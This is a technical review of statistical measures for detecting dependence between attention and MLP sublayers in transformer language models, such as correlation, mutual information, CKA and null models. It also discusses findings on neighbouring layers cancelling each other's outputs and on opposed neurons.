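$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(m_t-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (m_t-\bar m)^2}}.$$

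The Pearson correlation between two numbers is 1 or −1 when one is an exact linear function of the other. Gurnee and colleagues used it to match neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights, so they compared MLP neurons only with other MLP neurons.

Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and then applies the same formula. It detects any relationship that consistently rises or falls, even a curved one, and a single extreme value can't dominate it. But it ignores how far apart the values are. A GeLU neuron's activation is near zero at most tokens, and the difference between −0.01 and −0.02 at those tokens can count as much as the difference between 1 and 10 at the few tokens where it fires.

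Pearson and rank correlation both miss relationships that change direction. For example, a SwiGLU neuron that produces spikes computes nearly the square of its input. If a head sets that input to −1, 0 and 1 equally often, the neuron outputs 1, 0 and 1. Both correlations are then zero, even though the neuron's output depends completely on the head.

Distance correlation can detect this dependence. It starts with the distances between the attention values of every pair of tokens, and does the same for the MLP values. It subtracts the row and column means from each of these two tables and adds back the overall mean. If $D^a$ and $D^m$ are the resulting tables, then

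$$\mathrm{dCor} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s,t} D^a_{st}D^m_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} (D^a_{st})^2\;\sum_{s,t} (D^m_{st})^2}}}.$$

For the squaring neuron this gives 0.56. With unlimited data, distance correlation is zero only if the two quantities are independent, and it also works for whole vectors. On a finite sample it is above zero even for unrelated quantities, so the raw value is hard to interpret without a null model, which is the distribution the statistic would have if the sublayers were unrelated.

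Partial correlation asks how strongly two quantities correlate after accounting for a third quantity $z$:

$$r_{am\cdot z} = \frac{r_{am}-r_{az}\,r_{mz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{az}^2)(1-r_{mz}^2)}}.$$

If attention and the MLP each have a correlation of 0.8 with $z$ and of 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for $z$ is zero, so $z$ accounts for all of their linear relationship. But controlling for the wrong variable can create a correlation. Suppose the attention output $a$ and the MLP output $m$ are independent with equal variance, and $z$ is their sum. Each has a correlation of about 0.71 with $z$, and their partial correlation is −1. A researcher who controls for the residual stream after the layer, which contains both outputs, can therefore find a cancellation that doesn't exist.

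### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent, and it detects relationships of any shape. For the squaring neuron it is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the neuron's output. Calculating it requires the probability of every combination of values, which is easy to estimate for three values but very hard for vectors with thousands of dimensions. This is one reason to reduce each output to its norm.

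With two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, researchers can split the information into parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the equations:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,\qquad I(Y;X_1) = R+U_1,\qquad I(Y;X_2)=R+U_2.$$

In the toy layer, the neuron fires only when both heads write. If each head writes half of the time, independently of the other, the two heads together provide 0.81 bits of information about whether the neuron fires, while each head alone provides 0.31 bits.

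These are three equations with four unknowns, so the split also needs a definition of redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use one from 2010, by Williams and Beer:

$$R = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\{I(Y{=}y;X_1),\, I(Y{=}y;X_2)\},$$

where $I(Y{=}y;X_1)$ is the information that $X_1$ provides about the particular outcome $y$. In the toy layer, this gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy.

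This definition compares only the amounts of information, not their content. Suppose the target records the state of both heads. Each head then provides one bit that the other lacks, but because the amounts are equal, the formula counts one bit as redundant and another as synergistic. A high redundancy score may therefore mean only that two heads are equally informative about different things.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used an extension of this method to time series. The sources were the norms of two heads' outputs at one generated token, and the targets were the same two norms at the next. They paired heads with heads, except in one mixture-of-experts model, where they paired experts with experts. They left ordinary MLPs to future work. Their synergy scores therefore don't measure whether two heads jointly determine a neuron's activation. Measuring that would require using the heads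 as sources and the neuron as the target, as in the toy layer.

### Measures for whole vectors

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors at the same token:

$$\cos(a_t,m_t) = \frac{a_t\cdot m_t}{\lVert a_t\rVert\,\lVert m_t\rVert}.$$

Researchers usually average this statistic over many tokens. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used it to compare what different layers write. They then compared the sublayers in the same way, including attention with the MLP.

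Regression $R^2$ is the share of one output's variance that the best linear prediction from the other explains. With the means subtracted,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert M - AB\rVert^2}{\lVert M\rVert^2}.$$

$R^2$ depends on which sublayer is the predictor, so attention may predict the MLP's output better than the MLP predicts attention's. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses $R^2$ to measure how well the query, key or value vectors of a few heads predict those of another. It compares heads only with other heads, not with MLPs.

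Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in attention's output and one in the MLP's output so that the projections onto them have the highest possible Pearson correlation. It then finds a second pair of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which each output varies least, because they can make the result unstable.

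Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, used a version of SVCCA to build networks of similar attention heads. They compared only the heads' query vectors, which help determine where heads attend, so the comparison does not cover what the heads write. They also transformed the correlations to emphasise strong ones and then summed them, whereas SVCCA averages them. A pair of heads can therefore score higher just because more directions remain after the singular value decomposition step.

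Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares patterns of similarity between tokens. It computes the dot product of the attention outputs at every pair of tokens, which gives an $n \times n$ table, and builds a second table from the MLP outputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centring. It runs from 0 to 1. If the columns of $A$ and $M$ have mean zero, it equals

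$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert M^\top A\rVert^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert\,\lVert M^\top M\rVert}.$$

A high value of linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) means that tokens with similar attention outputs also tend to have similar MLP outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA for comparing the layers of neural networks and showed that it could match layers between networks trained from different random starting weights. Linear CKA detects only linear relationships. Kornblith et al. note that replacing its dot products with other similarity functions can make the numerator detect any kind of dependence, and that a certain family of functions turns the numerator into that of distance correlation.

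These measures can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose attention writes (±1, ±1), with all four combinations equally likely, and consider six ways the MLP could respond. With unlimited data, the scores are as follows.

| MLP output | Mean cosine | $R^2$ | Mean CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The opposite vector | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The vector turned by 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
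| The vector with its second coordinate multiplied by 10 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The vector multiplied by a random sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unrelated vector of the same kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the cosine distinguishes cancellation from reinforcement, so a high CKA can't show whether an MLP is adding to what attention wrote or removing it. But if the MLP's output is attention's output rotated to a perpendicular direction, the cosine is zero even though attention's output completely determines the MLP's. This is a serious gap, because a neuron that reads what a head has written will often write in a different direction.

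All four scores are zero when the sign is random, even though the MLP's output always lies on the same line as attention's. Each cosine is then either 1 or −1, so a plot of their distribution would show the relationship, but their average does not.

### When there are too few tokens

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, regression and CCA can easily find relationships that aren't there. Kornblith and colleagues proved that CCA, and any other measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations, can't distinguish representations that are at least as wide as the number of data points. With 4,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the average canonical correlation is normally 1 for any two outputs, including random ones. $R^2$ has the same problem because a linear prediction can then fit every token exactly.

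Having more tokens than dimensions reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. If attention and MLP outputs are unrelated, the expected $R^2$ on the tokens used for fitting is about $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and 30,000 tokens, this is 14%. CKA is also too high on small samples. For unrelated outputs that vary equally in every direction, it is about $d/(n+d)$, or 12% with the same numbers.

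The remedy for $R^2$ and CCA is to fit on one set of documents and compute the score on another. The *Representation Potentials* survey lists an unbiased version of CKA among the refinements to that measure.

### How unusual is a cosine of −0.1?

For cosine similarity, the natural null model is two random vectors. Take $u$ and $v$ with $d$ coordinates each, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and divide both by their lengths to get $\hat u$ and $\hat v$. The cosine is then $\sum_j \hat u_j \hat v_j$. Each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the mean is zero. The squares of the coordinates of $\hat u$ add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the same is true of $\hat v$. The products for different coordinates are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

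$$\mathrm{Var}(\cos) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac1d\cdot\frac1d = \frac1d.$$

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore 6.4 standard deviations from zero, which looks like strong evidence of a relationship.

This null model overstates how unusual a cosine is because a trained model's outputs don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues found that between 500 and 800 directions account for 80% of the variance in a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B. They built a second null model from the real outputs by pairing one layer's output at one token with the next layer's output at a different token. Across 16 layers, these shuffled cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which is the standard deviation expected for random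 vectors with about 940 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is only about three standard deviations from the mean of the shuffled cosines.

The difference matters when there are many tokens. If the shuffled cosines follow a bell curve, about 1 in 600 falls below −0.1. Across 1,000 tokens and 16 pairs of layers, that gives about 25 values below −0.1 by chance, so it would take a much larger count, such as hundreds, to be evidence of dependence. Comparing attention with the MLP requires a separate shuffled null, since their outputs may spread over a different number of directions.

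Shuffling destroys every connection between the two outputs at the same token, including those through a shared input. Patrawala and colleagues likewise note that both null models assume an independence that the architecture rules out. If the real cosines lie outside the shuffled range, the outputs are related, but the test doesn't show why.

A model with random weights is another useful baseline because it separates the effects of training from those of the architecture. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* reports an average $R^2$ below 0.05 between pairs of heads in an untrained Llama 3.1 8B. The value is low because a head that reads 128 random directions out of 4,096 should predict only about 128/4,096, or 3%, of what another random head reads, if the input varies equally in all directions. Five such heads together should predict about 16%, so the baseline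 has to use as many predictors as the real comparison does.

Some null models are too weak a test. Huang and colleagues compared the clustering in their networks of heads with that in randomly rewired networks in which each head kept its number of links. But if head 1 resembles heads 2 and 3, then heads 2 and 3 often resemble each other, so a network built from similarities will usually be more clustered than a rewired one. Because this is true for every transformer they studied, their comparisons between transformers are more informative than the fact that one network is more clustered than chance.

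### Fixed offsets and huge coordinates

Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so it can make unrelated outputs look strongly opposed. Suppose attention writes (3, ±1) and the MLP writes (−3, ±1), with the two signs chosen by independent coin flips. The dot product is −8 when the signs match and −10 when they differ, and both vectors have length $\sqrt{10}$. The cosine is −0.8 or −1, and its average is −0.9.

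The mean outputs are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Subtracting them leaves (0, ±1) for each sublayer, so the cosine is now 1 or −1 equally often and averages zero. The MLP removes most of what attention writes, but it removes the same amount at every token and doesn't respond to the part that changes.

The two averages measure different things, so it makes sense to report both. A shuffled null, which pairs outputs from different tokens, would also reveal the offset, because the average would still be −0.9. In Patrawala and colleagues' data the shuffled average is close to zero, so fixed offsets probably don't explain the negative cosines they found between neighbouring layers.

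Average effects measured separately for each sublayer can also mislead. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that, in all six combinations of model and dataset, attention increases the effective rank of the residual stream (roughly the number of directions it uses) and the MLP decreases it. But this could happen even if attention added the same amount on every example and the MLP removed the same amount, with neither responding to the other. A test for coupling would have to check whether the MLP removes most on the same examples where attention adds most.

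A few huge coordinates can distort cosine similarity even more than a fixed offset. The outputs (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 although their second coordinates are opposite. In models with massive activations, one token can inflate a correlation in the same way. Suppose two quantities are independent with a standard deviation of 1 over 999 tokens, but both equal 100 at the first token. Their Pearson correlation is then about 0.91, while their rank correlation stays near zero.

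The simplest remedy is to drop the first token and any other spike tokens, recompute the statistic without the largest coordinates, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Another is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but then coordinates that barely vary count as much as those that vary most. This removes differences in scale, which Kornblith and colleagues argue carry information because networks trained from different random weights develop similar large directions.

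### Shared inputs and parallel blocks

Attention and the MLP both read the residual stream, so their outputs can correlate even when neither affects the other. Suppose the stream holds a number $x$ at some token, and attention writes $x + e$, where $e$ comes from other tokens. Let $x$ and $e$ be independent with equal variance, and let the MLP write a copy of its input.

In a parallel block, the MLP reads only $x$. Its correlation with attention's output, $x + e$, is 0.71, entirely because both depend on $x$. In a sequential block, the MLP reads $x + (x + e)$, and the correlation rises to 0.95. Most of this correlation would exist even if attention had no effect on the MLP.

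Parallel blocks are a natural control for correlations within a layer, because their MLP doesn't read the attention output from the same layer. In Pythia or GPT-J, a same-layer correlation shows how much a shared input and training can produce by themselves. If the correlation is clearly stronger in GPT-2 or Llama, the excess could be due to attention's effect on the MLP.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because these model families also differ in training data, size and position encoding. Training could also have led the two sublayers of a parallel block to divide functions between them in a way that raises or lowers the correlation. Training two models that differ only in block type would be a cleaner test. The control also works only within a layer, since the next layer's MLP reads the attention output in both designs.

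Within a single model, partial correlation can account for the input that attention and the MLP share if the researcher controls for the vector that enters the layer. Controlling for the MLP's input instead would be a mistake in a sequential block, because that input already contains attention's output. Linear control will still leave some of the shared influence, because both sublayers respond nonlinearly to the residual stream.

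Token identity and position can also create a correlation between the two sublayers. Suppose a head's output norm and a neuron's activation are independent within two groups, newlines and other tokens, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If newlines make up half of the text and both quantities average 4 higher on newlines, the overall correlation is 0.8. Such differences occur in real text. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B oppose each other more often at newlines and numbers than at ordinary words, and more often later in a text.

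To remove the effects of token identity and position, a researcher can subtract the average for each token type and position before computing the statistic, or use a stricter shuffle that exchanges outputs only between occurrences of the same token at similar positions. A correlation that exceeds this stricter null must come from something more specific than the current token and its position.

### Neighbouring tokens and millions of pairs

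Significance tests usually assume independent observations, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Suppose the values at consecutive tokens have a correlation of $\rho_a$ for attention and $\rho_m$ for the MLP, and these correlations fade steadily with distance. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho_a\rho_m}{1+\rho_a\rho_m}.$$

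If both correlations are 0.9, then 10,000 tokens provide about as much evidence as 1,050 independent ones. The typical chance correlation is then about 0.03 instead of 0.01.

It is therefore safer to treat the document as the unit. Researchers can resample whole documents to get a confidence interval. For a null model, they can pair the attention outputs of one document with the MLP outputs at the same positions in another, which preserves both the effect of position and the similarity between neighbouring positions. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each head's query vectors over a whole answer, so each question gave one observation. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* has 480 observations, but they come from running 240 examples through two models, so the right unit to resample is the example.

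The last problem is the number of comparisons. GPT-2 Large has about 68 million head-neuron pairs in which the head comes first. If no pair were related, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 3.4 million. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so a correlation must be about 6.2 standard errors from zero to be significant. With 10,000 independent tokens, that threshold is a correlation of 0.06, but with an effective sample of 1,050 it is 0.19.

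Huang and colleagues used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction, for their two comparisons between important heads and the rest. With $k$ tests, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/k$, the next below $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on until one fails.

A shuffled null works better for millions of related pairs. The researcher records the largest correlation among all pairs after each shuffle, then keeps only the correlations in the unshuffled data that exceed 95% of these maxima. This accounts for many neurons behaving alike, so it doesn't assume that the tests are independent. The remaining pairs should also be checked on new text, because the strongest correlations in a search this large are partly due to chance and tend to shrink the second time even when they are real.

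## What do these statistics show in trained language models?

In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues tested, each layer partly cancels what the layer before it wrote. They added each layer's attention and MLP outputs, computed the cosine similarity between these sums for every pair of layers, and averaged over about 100,000 tokens. The cosine between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and the lowest values were near −0.4. The sums from layers further apart were roughly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

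A cosine of −0.2 means modest cancellation. If two layers write vectors of length 1 with this cosine, the second removes 20% of the first. The rest of the second vector has length 0.98 and is orthogonal to the first.

The outputs of neighbouring layers oppose each other far more than either null model (random vectors or outputs shuffled between tokens) would predict. With shuffled outputs, a cosine below −0.1 would occur only about once every 20 tokens across the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B. In text that the model generated, an average newline had 12.4 such pairs and the word "sustainability" had 7.6.

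Patrawala and colleagues chose −0.1 as the cutoff because the cosines form two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. They interpret the clusters as evidence that cancellation is a distinct kind of event rather than the tail of a single distribution. But the distribution pools all layers, and cancellation is concentrated in the earlier ones. Two clusters would also appear if the cosines were usually negative in early layers and usually positive in late ones, without any switch at particular tokens.

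### Training and token types

Cancellation develops during pretraining. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven training snapshots each of OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers showed no consistent opposition at step 33,000, about 5% of the way through training. Negative cosines had appeared in the middle layers by step 135,500 (21%), then strengthened and spread to more layers. The architecture was the same throughout, so it can't be the whole explanation, and fine-tuning can't be the cause because it comes after pretraining. Patrawala and colleagues used only about 500 tokens of a programming tutorial for this test, but say that the choice made little difference once the text was long enough.

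Normalisation is a possible cause of this cancellation. It removes information about the residual stream's length from each sublayer's input, so a sublayer might write too much and the next layer would then have to correct it. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 give some evidence against this explanation, because both still show strong cancellation even though they normalise the sublayers' outputs, which should make the stream's length more predictable. Cancellation also removes only some parts of the previous layer's output, whereas a correction for length alone would shrink all of it.

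The amount of cancellation varies by token. Patrawala and colleagues ran 100 writing prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and counted the neighbouring pairs with cosines below −0.1 at each of about 79,000 tokens. Counts were high at dates, punctuation, newlines and numbers, and zero at the marker at the start of the text. They suggest that cancellation is more common at tokens whose meaning depends on context. In separate texts, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding context.

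Some of these figures are less informative than they look. "Jul", "Today" and "user" each occur exactly 100 times, with the same count every time (14, 13 and 12). They almost certainly come from a fixed header that the chat format places before every prompt, so the 100 occurrences amount to one observation. The highest average, 16.7 for "202", probably also comes mostly from dates in this header. These tokens are near the start of the text, where there is little context, so their high counts don't fit the proposed explanation well. The start marker is also a poor test of that explanation, because besides lacking context it is usually the attention sink.

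### Which sublayer opposes which

Patrawala and colleagues also compared the sublayers separately. The average cosines had the following signs.

| Earlier output | Later output | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention in another layer | Positive |
| Attention | MLP in the same layer or a later one | Negative |
| MLP | Attention in a later layer | Negative |
| MLP | MLP in the next layer | Negative |

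They conclude that MLPs do most of the cancelling, because MLP outputs oppose both earlier attention and earlier MLP outputs, while attention outputs oppose only earlier MLP outputs.

These signs help to explain the result for whole layers. If $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $i$, the dot product between two neighbouring layers is

$$(a_i+m_i)\cdot(a_{i+1}+m_{i+1}) = a_i\cdot a_{i+1} + a_i\cdot m_{i+1} + m_i\cdot a_{i+1} + m_i\cdot m_{i+1}.$$

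The first term tends to be positive and the other three negative. The sum doesn't include $a_i\cdot m_i$, the product of the two outputs within one layer, so the whole-layer cosine can't detect the most direct form of cancellation between attention and the MLP. For example, if attention writes (1, 0) and the MLP in the same layer writes (−1, 1), the MLP removes everything attention wrote, but the layer's total output is just (0, 1). Comparing the sublayers separately can detect this cancellation.

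The table is weaker evidence about which output causes which. Attention outputs in different layers tend to point in similar directions, so an MLP that opposes its own layer's attention output will usually also oppose the previous layer's, even if it responds to only one of them. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the sublayers may oppose one another because they write in the same small set of directions. Their null models and interventions apply only to whole layers, so much of the opposition between attention and MLP outputs may still come from their shared input.

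### Scaling the previous layer's output

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B. Where layer $i$ wrote the vector $c$, they replaced it with $(1+\alpha)c$ in the input to layer $i+1$, varying $\alpha$ from −1 (which removes $c$) to 1 (which doubles it). They measured the cosine between $c$ and what layer $i+1$ wrote.

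As $\alpha$ increased, layer $i+1$ opposed $c$ more strongly, and the relationship was close to linear. This is good evidence of a direct effect, because everything else in the input stayed the same. The response started to level off when more than twice the original vector was added. Removing $c$ completely often made the cosine positive, especially in earlier layers, so layer $i+1$ wrote some of what layer $i$ would have written.

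An example shows how both results can occur. Suppose $c$ has length 1 and layer $i+1$ writes $0.3c$ when $c$ is absent, perhaps because both layers compute something similar from the earlier stream. The layer also subtracts $0.5c$ for every unit of $c$ in its input. With the normal input it writes $0.3c - 0.5c = -0.2c$. With $c$ removed it writes $0.3c$, and with $c$ doubled it writes $-0.7c$. The observed value of −0.2 combines reinforcement with a stronger cancellation, so the cosine can be modest even when the causal effect is large.

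The experiment doesn't show that the response is specific to the previous layer. Showing this would require a control that adds a vector of the same length from elsewhere, such as the output of a much earlier layer. If layer $i+1$ opposes that vector just as strongly, it probably limits anything large in certain directions, regardless of which component wrote it.

### Which directions disappear

Patrawala and colleagues then asked whether a layer shrinks the whole of the previous output or removes only parts of it. They used the layer's Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for any small change $\Delta$ in its input. The layer opposes the change if $\Delta^\top J\Delta$ is negative. This number depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, $\bar J = (J+J^\top)/2$, so

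$$\Delta^\top J\Delta = \Delta^\top \bar J\Delta = \sum_k \lambda_k q_k^2,$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\bar J$ and $q_k$ is the component of $\Delta$ along eigenvector $k$. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction that the layer opposes, and a positive one marks a direction that it reinforces. With an eigenvalue of −1, the layer subtracts one unit along that direction for every unit added.

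The analysis compared 50 cases with a cosine below −0.1 to 50 without, using the 50 eigenvectors in each case along which the previous layer's output was largest. In the cancelling cases, the eigenvalues formed two clusters, one near −1 and the other near 0.5, so the layer seems to remove some parts of the previous output completely and strengthen others. In the remaining cases, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. Overall, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative.

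This is good evidence against uniform shrinking, but "removed completely" needs some qualification. The 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the previous output's variance. The Jacobian also describes only small changes. Its error was about 5% when Patrawala and colleagues changed the previous output by less than a tenth, so using it to infer full removal is an extrapolation.

There is a further problem with treating positive and negative eigenvalues as separate acts of reinforcement and removal. Suppose a layer moves a feature from the first coordinate to the second, so that it responds to (1, 0) by writing (−1, 1) and ignores (0, 1). Then

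$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues of $\bar J$ are about −1.21 and 0.21. A layer that rejects nothing, but only rewrites a feature in another direction, can therefore produce one clearly negative eigenvalue and one positive eigenvalue.

The difference matters for propose-and-reject, the explanation that Patrawala and colleagues favour. In this explanation, one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which has gathered more context through attention, removes the wrong ones. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the right one. Patrawala and colleagues state that they did not test this explanation. A test would require identifying the features that a layer removes and checking whether they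 are wrong for the context.

Another possibility is that an MLP's output is useful only briefly. The attention sublayer of the next layer could copy it to other tokens, after which that layer's MLP could erase it. This would fit the signs in the table and Elhage and colleagues' idea of memory management. It would also explain why a model might erase something after only one layer could use it, which Patrawala and colleagues find puzzling. No one has tested this account either, and the experiments by Patrawala and colleagues don't measure whether cancellation improves the model's predictions.

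### Neurons that write against their own input

An MLP could cancel a head's output with the kind of neuron that Elhage and colleagues noticed, whose output weights point against its input weights. Suppose a neuron reads the first coordinate of the stream and has output weights (−0.5, 0), a ReLU activation and no bias. If a head writes 1.5 to that coordinate and earlier components have left 0.5, the neuron reads 2 and writes −1. If the head's output doubles, the neuron reads 3.5 and writes −1.75, so its opposition grows linearly, as in the scaling experiment. The neuron's Jacobian has an eigenvalue of −0.5, and two such neurons would together reduce the coordinate to zero.

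These neurons are common. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on web text, and scored each neuron by the dot product

$$m_h = \bar u_h\cdot v_h.$$

Here $v_h$ holds the neuron's output weights, and $\bar u_h$ is the direction in the stream that most increases its activation, taking normalisation into account and averaging over many tokens. In the largest models, 83% of neurons had negative scores, compared with half before training. Of the neurons with the 16 largest absolute scores in each layer, 98.5% had negative scores.

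Oh and colleagues tested whether training matches each neuron's input weights to its output weights by shuffling which output weights went with which input weights. The symmetry of the MLP's Jacobian depends on this pairing, and the Jacobian was closer to symmetric in every trained model than in any of its shuffled versions. From the fifth to the twenty-first layer of the largest models, negative eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part made up more than 90% of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, compared with about 50% after shuffling. Patrawala and colleagues also found many negative eigenvalues in whole layers of Llama, so MLPs alone may account for much of that result.

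Training also seems to maintain the opposition. When Oh and colleagues moved output weights to other neurons partway through training, the output weights gradually turned to fit their new neurons' input weights, while the input weights barely changed. Reversing the output weights of opposed neurons shifted the model's predictions toward common tokens.

They also cite Gerstner and colleagues (2026), who used the angle between input and output weights to sort neurons in gated models into "strengthening" and "weakening" types. Weakening neurons are a plausible source of cancellation in Llama and the other gated models that Patrawala and colleagues studied. But a gated neuron can also change sign, as in the subject-verb agreement example, so its weights alone may not show whether it removes a direction or adds to it. Oh and colleagues warn that what a neuron's weights suggest can differ from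 what it does.

The link between opposed neurons and cancellation between layers is an inference that neither study tests, and it has two difficulties. First, an opposed neuron responds to whatever lies along its input direction, regardless of which layer wrote it. Second, if each layer removed half of a feature, the layer after next would also oppose the layer that wrote the feature, but Patrawala and colleagues found opposition only between neighbouring layers. The eigenvalues near −1 may explain this, since complete removal in one layer leaves nothing for later layers to oppose.

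According to Oh and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found that most frequently active neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia have nearly opposite input and output weights. Yet neighbouring GPT-2 layers don't oppose each other on average, so these neurons are not enough to produce opposition between layers. They might act mainly on the attention output of their own layer, which the whole-layer cosine doesn't capture, or on older parts of the residual stream. Repeating Patrawala and colleagues' comparison of separate sublayers on GPT-2 could distinguish these possibilities.

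Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training. GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply it after each sublayer. Dropout could make cancellation less reliable, because a vector and the one meant to cancel it would lose different coordinates. Training otherwise identical models with and without dropout would test this.

### Depth

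Whether a layer tends to remove or reinforce what is already in the residual stream depends on its depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths problems from GSM8K. It divided the length of each sublayer's output by the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was larger for attention than for the MLP.

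A drop like this is partly expected. The stream grows as layers add to it, so an output of constant length becomes a smaller share of the total. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each output and the residual stream it is added to. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it switched abruptly to positive. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing features and a positive one as strengthening them. They add that the measure misses new features a layer writes while erasing others, and that the signs are harder to interpret when features share directions.

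The comparison with the whole stream is different from the comparison between neighbouring layers. The stream $x$ is the token's embedding $x_0$ plus the outputs $c_j$ of all earlier layers, so for a new layer's output $c$,

$$x\cdot c = x_0\cdot c + \sum_j c_j\cdot c.$$

In Patrawala and colleagues' data, the term for the previous layer is usually negative and the other layers' terms are zero or positive, so the total could have either sign. The negative cosines in Llama 3.1 70B therefore imply either that layers cancel recent outputs more than they agree with older ones, or that they also remove part of the original embedding, which the comparison between layers doesn't include. A fixed offset in the stream could also contribute.

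Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that a rare but important dependence would be visible. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, but it affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

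A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the very end. An effect on a later token has to pass through attention, so heads seem to move little of what late MLPs write. Two of the routes between the sublayers, in which a later head copies an MLP's output or an MLP changes a later head's keys, therefore operate mainly in the first half of this model.

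Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's output only from the input to a particular later layer, and found that layers which depend strongly on each other are not always close together. This is consistent with the finding that cancellation occurs between neighbours. A layer can use what a distant layer wrote without writing anything along the same direction, and the cosine between their outputs would then be zero.

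They found no sign that harder maths problems, or questions that need more reasoning steps, shift the computation to later layers. They also trained linear maps that predict the stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. This supports comparing models by relative depth, for example the first half of one with the first half of another, rather than by layer number.

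### Attention spreads tokens apart, MLPs compress them

Another measure by which the sublayers have opposite effects is effective rank. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* computes it from the covariance between token positions. For one prompt and one layer, it subtracts the average vector over all tokens and makes a table of how similar each pair of tokens is. If $p_k$ is eigenvalue $k$ of this table divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

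$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. In the 14 models tested, the effective rank fell to a minimum in an early or middle layer and then rose again. The study measured the sublayers' contributions at this minimum in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Sublayer | Change in effective rank | 95% confidence interval |
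|---|---|---|
| Attention | +5.4% | +1.3% to +10.6% |
| MLP | −6.6% | −12.9% to −1.7% |

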